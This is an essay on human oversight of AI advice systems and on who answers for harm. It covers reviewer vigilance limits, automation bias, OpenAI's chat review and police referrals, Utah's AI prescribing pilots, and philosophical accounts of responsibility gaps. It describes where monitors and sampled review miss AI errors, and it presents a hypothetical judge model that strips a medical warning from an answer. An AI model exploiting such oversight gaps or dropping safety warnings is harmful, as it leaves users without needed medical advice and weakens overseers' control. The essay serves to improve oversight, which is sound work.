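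Approving every reply before the client sees it would be much harder, because a reviewer would have to be available at all hours and clients would have to wait for answers. It would be close to impossible for ChatGPT. If 300 million people each asked one health question a week and a reviewer spent one minute on each answer, OpenAI would need 125,000 full-time reviewers.

The argument about attention has more support, though the paper cites only one work for it, Norman Mackworth's *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance* (1950). Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps for two hours and had to respond whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and a little over a quarter in each later one. Their attention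 faded, but they still caught nearly three-quarters in the last half hour, and the task was far duller than reading conversations.

Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Because a good model rarely gives bad answers, its reviewers have a harder time spotting the ones it does give.

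Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and overlook what it doesn't point out. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists' task is much closer to approving a fluent draft than watching a pointer is, and the results are worse.

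A clinician who has to approve every answer will therefore probably let many bad ones through, but that doesn't in itself make the system less safe. A clinician who misses half of the bad answers still halves the number that reach users. The clinician would reduce safety only if they made good answers worse, or if the company dropped other checks because it thought the clinician would catch everything.

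Alerts have the same weakness, although Scult and colleagues claim that their approach reduces automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with no automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered, while those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it missed. A therapist who expects an alert whenever a client is in danger may likewise stop reading the conversations that don't set one off. Grow Therapy's random sample is a sensible protection against this, but its value depends on how many conversations the clinicians read, which the paper doesn't report.

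### OpenAI's reviewers and police referrals

OpenAI's reviewers face far more text than Grow Therapy's and don't know the people who wrote it. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, a US journalism organisation, describes a "tiny group" that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. One former worker, Sarah, felt as though she was reading people's diaries for a living. Even at ten seconds per message, one person would need about 70 working weeks to read a million messages.

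OpenAI also has people read chats to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that these chats can include sensitive personal information. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) says the company hired hundreds of contractors for the work. Their reading may improve answers for future users, but it isn't meant to help the person who wrote the message.

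Reviewers tend to find only the problems their employer asks them to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigations team at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

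OpenAI now publishes one figure about what its reviews lead to. In a post of 30 October 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company wrote that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or a little more than two a day. The post gives no breakdown by outcome or place and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no baseline. Like California's count of crisis referrals, the figure can't measure how many cases the company missed.

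OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. The most useful figures would be how long it took for a person to read flagged messages, how many were never read, and how many referrals were mistaken.

Software can act sooner than any human reviewer. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This avoids the delay of human review, but a person may see the case only after the software has acted, if at all.

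A reviewer who reads a message in time may still lack the power to act on it. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's rule for alerting the police required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. If the company's leaders overruled the safety team, as the victims' families allege, it would be unfair to blame the team for the company's decision not to alert the police. A record of what each reviewer recommended would be the team's best defence.

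### Utah's staged pilots

A pilot in Utah reduces human review as the AI system builds up a record. The pilot began in October 2026 and lets a system from Nolla Health choose and prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and other topical medicines. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a sample each week.

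The first two stages can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If the system made a serious error with 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. After 500 patients without a serious error, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Both calculations assume that the physician notices every error, which the mammography study suggests is optimistic.

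Reviewing prescriptions afterwards makes sense for acne, because a patient uses a cream for weeks. A physician who finds a bad prescription the next day can usually stop it after one or two applications. The same delay would be much riskier for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, requires more approvals at the start. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an overview by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, reviewers read a random sample of about 10%.

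Suppose such a system makes 1,000 renewals a week and gets five of them wrong. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one error in the first week and an 88% chance within four weeks, so the reviewers would probably discover the fault in that time. But for each patient who gets a wrong renewal, there is a 90% chance that no reviewer ever reads it.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the Doctronic pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The state refused to suspend the pilot and, according to Hooper Lundy, found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". It also noted that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. Because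 the state relied partly on this oversight to justify continuing the pilot, it is important that the physicians can catch errors.

Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The company's terms of service may not exclude liability to patients for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. But these clauses don't stop Nolla from blaming the physician who approved the prescription.

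### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

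One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. But a valve had stuck open while a light on their control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, not that the valve had closed.

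A reviewer could make a similar mistake by taking a judge model's label ALLOW as proof that an answer is medically safe.

Suppose the company behind the support app hired a psychiatrist to approve 60 answers an hour, but showed only the rewritten version of each. The psychiatrist sees a kind reply with a green tick beside it and approves it. When the user relapses, the company points out that a doctor approved the answer. The psychiatrist is the only person involved who could lose a medical licence, but had one minute to review the answer, never saw the warning that had been removed, and had no say over the criteria that led to its removal.

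The reviewing psychiatrist would still deserve some of the blame. The user had asked whether to stay off an antidepressant, and a psychiatrist who read the question should have noticed that the reply contained no medical advice. Using Elish's idea to clear every reviewer who worked with a flawed system would excuse too much. How much blame is fair depends on whether a careful psychiatrist could have kept noticing such omissions at that pace.

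### What a reviewer needs

It is fair to hold reviewers answerable for a fault only if they could have known about it and done something about it. To know about the missing warning, the psychiatrist needs to see the user's message, the draft, the revision and the reason for the change. Reviewers also need to be qualified in the subject, because a psychiatrist can recognise when it is dangerous to leave out withdrawal and a customer service worker would miss it.

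To correct an answer, the psychiatrist must be able to hold it, edit it and contact the user if it has already gone out. They also need a way to challenge the rule. Otherwise, they could restore the same warning 50 times a day while the judge model kept removing it. They may not have the authority to change the criteria themselves, but someone who does should have to reply to their objection.

Reviewers can make little use of their knowledge and power without enough time. A company that expects 60 approvals an hour, or pays by the approval, gives them a reason to check less carefully. It should measure how many errors they catch at that pace. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to some baggage X-rays, which shows how many each screener misses and lets screeners see apparent threats more often. An advice company could add drafts with known faults to the approval queue, as long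 as no user could receive them.

A reviewer should also answer only for the work they were given. A therapist can be asked why they ignored an alert, but not why the safety model failed to send one. Someone who reads a 10% sample isn't responsible for the other 90%, but the manager who chose 10% should have to explain why that was enough.

Accident investigators use a substitution test to separate a person's mistake from a badly designed job. They ask whether another qualified person would probably have done the same in that situation. The company could show the antidepressant answer to ten other psychiatrists, on the same screen and at the same pace, mixed in with dozens of ordinary answers. If eight approved it too, most of the fault would lie in how the company had set up the review. If only one did, the psychiatrist who first approved it would have more to explain. The test works only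 if the log shows what was on the original reviewer's screen and how long they had to read it.

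## How should responsibility be divided when software rewrites the advice?

If most psychiatrists would have approved the answer without its warning, there is little point in blaming the one who did. The fault lies earlier, with the people who chose the counselling criteria, supplied the models or decided that nobody needed to check the revisions. Philosophers say it is hard to hold any of them responsible, both because too many people contributed and because nobody had enough control over the software.

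### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) examined the problem of many hands in government and proposed judging each person by what they caused and what they could have done differently. Thompson rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applies this to large organisations. People share responsibility for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, unless they were excusably ignorant or had no real choice. Some common excuses are weak by these tests.

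Suppose the support app ran two checks in a row, and each would have removed the warning. Each vendor could say that its check made no difference, because the other would have removed the warning anyway. If we accept that excuse from both, nobody caused the omission. Thompson proposes asking whether each check would have made the difference without the other. Both would have, so both vendors contributed to the omission.

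Ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen that particular one, if they could have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely. The head of product who approved the app's criteria could have known that people who use a support app would mention medication, even though they couldn't have known what this user would write on 14 November.

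Describing the failure precisely also helps in assigning responsibility. It is hard to say who caused "a bad answer", but a particular person decided to launch the app before a psychiatrist had reviewed its criteria. Even so, Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than the sum of its members' individual faults.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who use language models as counsellors, points out that no single company or person controls a specific output, so each can play down its share of responsibility by citing the complexity of the system.

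### Matthias's responsibility gap

The classic argument that lack of control is a genuine excuse is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). One of its examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. One day, the lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The argument has five premises:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do.
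2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control as long as it works the way the manual describes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has more information than they do or works where no expert is available.
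5. Society can't, or won't, do without these machines.

Matthias concludes that for a growing number of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

The premise that machines change their own rules is mostly false for the support app. The app's models don't learn from each conversation, and its criteria and pass marks stay the same until someone changes them. Matthias could instead make the weaker claim that nobody can predict a particular answer, which is true.

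The argument then depends on whether control requires predicting each thing the machine does. Matthias says in a footnote that statistics on lift performance don't help assign responsibility, because they don't rule out an error. This is the weakest step in the argument. A restaurant whose fridge fails one night in fifty can't predict which diner will fall ill, but it knows enough to replace the fridge. In the invented test described earlier, the judge cut the share of answers that included the warning from 92% to 59%. A deployer with that result would know enough to change the criteria.

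The premise that we can't do without the machine also fails here. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. A company that rewrites drafts can always send the draft unchanged. That would sometimes be worse, but the company could at least have stopped the judge from removing medical warnings. Supervision is also possible, because although nobody can read millions of answers, a psychiatrist could read the criteria in an afternoon.

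One of Matthias's examples suggests a better account. The designer of a program that detects lung cancer has made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. Matthias calls this choice correct and argues that the designer isn't responsible for the false alarms, provided everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. But if the choice was correct, somebody made it and can defend it, and a patient who gets a false alarm could reasonably ask to hear the defence.

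A deployer may test carefully, act on the results and still harm someone. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance. Insurance can compensate the user, but they would still need another way to find out what happened.

### Can someone answer without full control?

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises Daniel Tigard's argument that there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a human, and that if we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. This is little help to a user who has relapsed and wants to know why the app left out the risk of withdrawal. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues instead that the gap is really either the problem of many hands or a question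 about whether groups can be responsible. The antidepressant case fits the problem of many hands well, because the omission goes back to decisions particular people made.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call knowledge and control a "red herring". Psychological research suggests that people often don't know why they acted and make up reasons when asked, yet we still expect them to answer for what they did. Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses, each of which leads to a permanent disability. One comes from a doctor who can't explain the mistake even in hindsight, and the other from an AI system where the only medical professional involved checks a sample of the results. The doctor is clearly responsible despite having no explanation.

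Vallor and Vierkant think the main difference between the two cases is vulnerability. The doctor has a relationship with the patient and could lose their reputation, income or professional status. When many people each do a small part of the work on an AI system, the patient's anger may not reach any of them, so it can't push them to do better. Vallor and Vierkant also define an answer broadly, so someone may owe an apology, a remedy or a change in how they work. If you borrow a friend's car, park it safely and see another driver scrape it, you owe your friend an account of what happened even though you did nothing wrong.

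This explains why a statement from a company can leave a harmed user dissatisfied. But whoever faces the user needs the power to change something. If a company gave the job to a junior employee with no say over the criteria, it would create another moral crumple zone.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why someone can be answerable for harm they couldn't foresee. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence, and it might send a confidential draft to the wrong person. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view, arguing that people can't answer for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that she has that opportunity because she can take precautions against that type of harm.

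Answering is not the same as accepting blame. She might justify her instructions, offer an excuse, show that the agent didn't cause the harm, or apologise. This greatly weakens Matthias's worry about injustice, because asking a blameless person for an explanation is far less unfair than punishing them.

Baum and colleagues consider only cases in which one person supervises one or more agents. They leave out cases in which an organisation is in charge or several people share control. An advice app usually involves both, so their account doesn't determine which company should be responsible for what.

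### Five versions of the antidepressant case

Suppose the deployer of the support app chose the judge's criteria, but rents the first model from a provider and the judge model from a vendor. In each version below, the user stays off the tablets and relapses.

| What went wrong | Who controlled the cause? | Who could foresee it? | Who could prevent it most cheaply? | Who can explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
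| The judge removed a sound warning | Deployer, through the criteria | Deployer, by testing questions about medication | Deployer, by exempting medical warnings | Deployer, if it kept the draft and verdict |
| The judge passed a harmful draft | Provider, whose model wrote it | All three companies, as a general risk | Deployer, by adding a criterion on medical safety | Nobody completely |
| A manager set the crisis threshold badly | Deployer | Deployer, from test results | Deployer | The manager |
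| The provider changed the model without notice | Provider | Neither provider nor deployer alone | Provider, by giving notice | Provider and deployer together |
| The user ignored a clear warning | User | User, and the deployer for users in general | User | User for the choice, deployer for the answer |

When the judge removes a sound warning, the deployer is responsible under all four tests, because it could have found the fault with simple arithmetic. In the human counselling sessions that Kim and colleagues used to set their pass marks, the judge counted an average of 0.08 confrontations in good sessions and 0.83 in bad ones. The midpoint is about 0.46. Since the scale counts a warning as a confrontation, a deployer that used this midpoint as its limit would reject any draft with even one warning.

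The tests give different answers about who is responsible for the harmful draft. Suppose it reads, "You've done the hard part, so there's no need to start again." The provider's model wrote that sentence, but the deployer could have added a criterion on medical safety for much less than the provider would spend on retraining. The vendor can reply that its judge applied the criteria it was given. The vendor would have more to explain if those criteria had covered medical safety and the judge had missed the problem.

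In the threshold case, the user's message has a risk score of 0.12. A manager had recently raised the threshold for using the more careful crisis model from 0.10 to 0.50. All four tests point to the manager's side as responsible, but the relapse doesn't prove that the decision was bad. The old threshold might have sent thousands of ordinary conversations to the crisis model. The decision was bad if the manager had results showing that the new threshold missed too many risks, or raised it without testing.

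The provider changed the model without telling the deployer and without knowing the deployer's criteria. Kim and colleagues paired the same judge with five models and measured how well the replies drew out the client's own reasons to change. The judge's supervision slightly raised this score for GPT-6 Sol, lowered it for GPT-5-nano, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference for Qwen3-8B. A check that helps one model may therefore make its replacement worse. Notifying the deployer would take the provider almost no effort and would let the deployer repeat its tests. The deployer also bears some responsibility if it signed a contract that allowed unannounced changes.

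In the last version, the user read "Call your prescriber today before you decide" and chose not to call. The deployer must still explain what happened, and can do so by showing the answer it sent. If the app had softened the warning to "you might want to check in with your prescriber", it would be much less clear that the user had ignored anything.

None of the four tests is a safe basis for deciding who must answer for harm. If the duty depended on who could explain the harm, a deployer could escape it by deleting its records. If it depended on actual foresight, a company that never tested its app would have the best excuse. If it depended on who could most easily have prevented the harm, it could fall on the user even when a warning is missing, because anyone can ring a pharmacist, but a user who doesn't know the warning is missing has less reason to ring. If it depended on control, it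 could fall on a provider that has never heard of the app.

### Three rules for who must answer

A rule agreed in advance would spare the user from having to apply these tests. There are three main candidates:

- The deployer answers to the user for everything and recovers its costs from the other companies where it can.
- Each company answers for its own component.
- Whoever sets the rewriting criteria answers for the rewrite.

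Holding companies responsible might discourage them from adding safety checks. The invented figures from the discussion of liability show when this is likely. In that example, a check cut an app's seriously harmful answers from 100 a year to 25, five of which the check caused. Suppose the provider's model produced all of the original 100, and the deployer runs the check.

| Rule | Harmful answers the deployer must answer for without the check | With the check |
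|---|---|---|
| The deployer answers for everything | 100 | 25 |
| Each company answers for its own component | 0 | 5, or 25 if missed answers count as failures of the check |
| Whoever sets the criteria answers for the rewrite | 0 | 5 |

If the deployer is responsible for everything, adding the check reduces its burden by three-quarters. Under the other two rules, the deployer is responsible for nothing until it adds the check, even though the check makes users much safer. The objection is therefore strong against those two rules but weak against making the deployer fully responsible.

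The component rule also makes users pursue several companies, and they may find that none is responsible. In the antidepressant case, each component worked as designed, but the combination failed. Ojewale and colleagues note that failures in AI systems can arise where the work of different organisations meets, which is where this rule is least useful.

The criteria rule identifies the right people in the antidepressant case, but it doesn't cover a harmful draft that the judge approved, because there was no rewrite. If an app applies a scale developed for human counsellors to medication, the rule should be worded to hold responsible whoever decided to use the scale there, not the psychologists who developed it. Even then, if the deployer bought a check with the vendor's standard criteria, the user might have to pursue a vendor they had never heard of.

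Making the deployer responsible for everything gives the user one company to contact, but a small deployer may be unable to get money, or even an explanation, from a large provider. It could also go out of business before the user complains. And a provider that never hears from harmed users has less reason to improve its model. Contracts should therefore require providers and vendors to give notice of changes and help with complaints. Users should also be able to contact those providers and vendors directly if the deployer has closed or won't respond.

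It may be fair to make a deployer answer for harm even when nobody was at fault. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, sets out conditions for this. Among other things, the harm must be more than trivial, someone must be able to address it, there must be reasons to call on a specific person, and there must be no other way to achieve the same good. A deployer can usually meet these conditions because it can contact the user, investigate and correct the app.

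The best arrangement uses each rule where it works. The deployer should answer to the user, whatever the cause. Within the deployer, the person who set the criteria should answer for what the judge removes. Between the companies, each should answer for its own component, so the deployer could recover costs from a provider that changed its model without notice. Baum and colleagues argue that responsibility is "not a pie", so one company's duty to answer doesn't reduce another's. They treat the order in which to ask the companies as a governance question. Liability law may divide compensation differently.

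### Who approves the criteria, changes them and replies to complaints?

Thompson recommends making specific people responsible for monitoring how an organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to do so. These people need to be independent but also know the organisation well, which often means depending on colleagues for information. Thompson admits that this solution to the problem of many hands adds more people, but their duties are clear.

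One person should approve the rewriting criteria, because a committee can approve something that every member would reject. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes this problem in group decisions. Suppose three people vote separately on whether the criteria meet each of three requirements, and the criteria pass if each requirement gets a majority. If each person thinks the criteria fail a different requirement, every vote is two to one in favour, and the criteria pass even though all three people would reject them.

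| | Clinically sound? | Suitable for users? | Technically reliable? | Would this person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head of product | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The committee approves |

After a bad answer, each member can truthfully say that they thought the criteria were unfit for use. The psychiatrist was also outvoted on the only question that required psychiatric expertise.

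The approver for a support app should be a clinician who can delay its launch and has no bonus that depends on the launch. An outside clinician could review the criteria every year, since the approver still works for the company. Each approval should list the subjects it covers. Under this arrangement, the head of product couldn't have approved the criteria and left the psychiatrist's review until the end of the year.

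Anyone should be able to propose a change, but only the approver should be able to make it permanent, even if it only changes a pass mark. On-call staff need limited emergency powers, such as exempting answers about medication from rewriting for a few days. They shouldn't switch off the whole check without good reason, because that could release the harmful drafts it was catching. A new version of either model should require new tests and a new approval, even if the criteria stay the same. Every change should go into the audit trail.

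*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends a table that names the owner of each task, including approving deployment, running the system, independent audit and redress for users. The deployer's owner of redress should reply to complaints, and should have access to the draft and the verdict and the authority to get information from the provider and the vendor. The person who approved deployment shouldn't hold this role, because they would be judging their own decision. But they should have to read complaints and respond in writing, which would give them some of the exposure that Vallor and Vierkant find missing.

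The investigation should establish who made which decision, even if the reply to the user doesn't name those people. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame, arguing that this made its report less useful to later decision-makers. An internal report that blames only "the process" would have the same fault.

In the antidepressant case, the reply should begin with the missing advice to call the prescriber, because the user may still be off the tablets. It should then explain that the first draft included a warning and that a rule meant for counselling led to its removal. If the approver decides to keep the rule, the reply should explain why and tell the user where they can challenge the decision.
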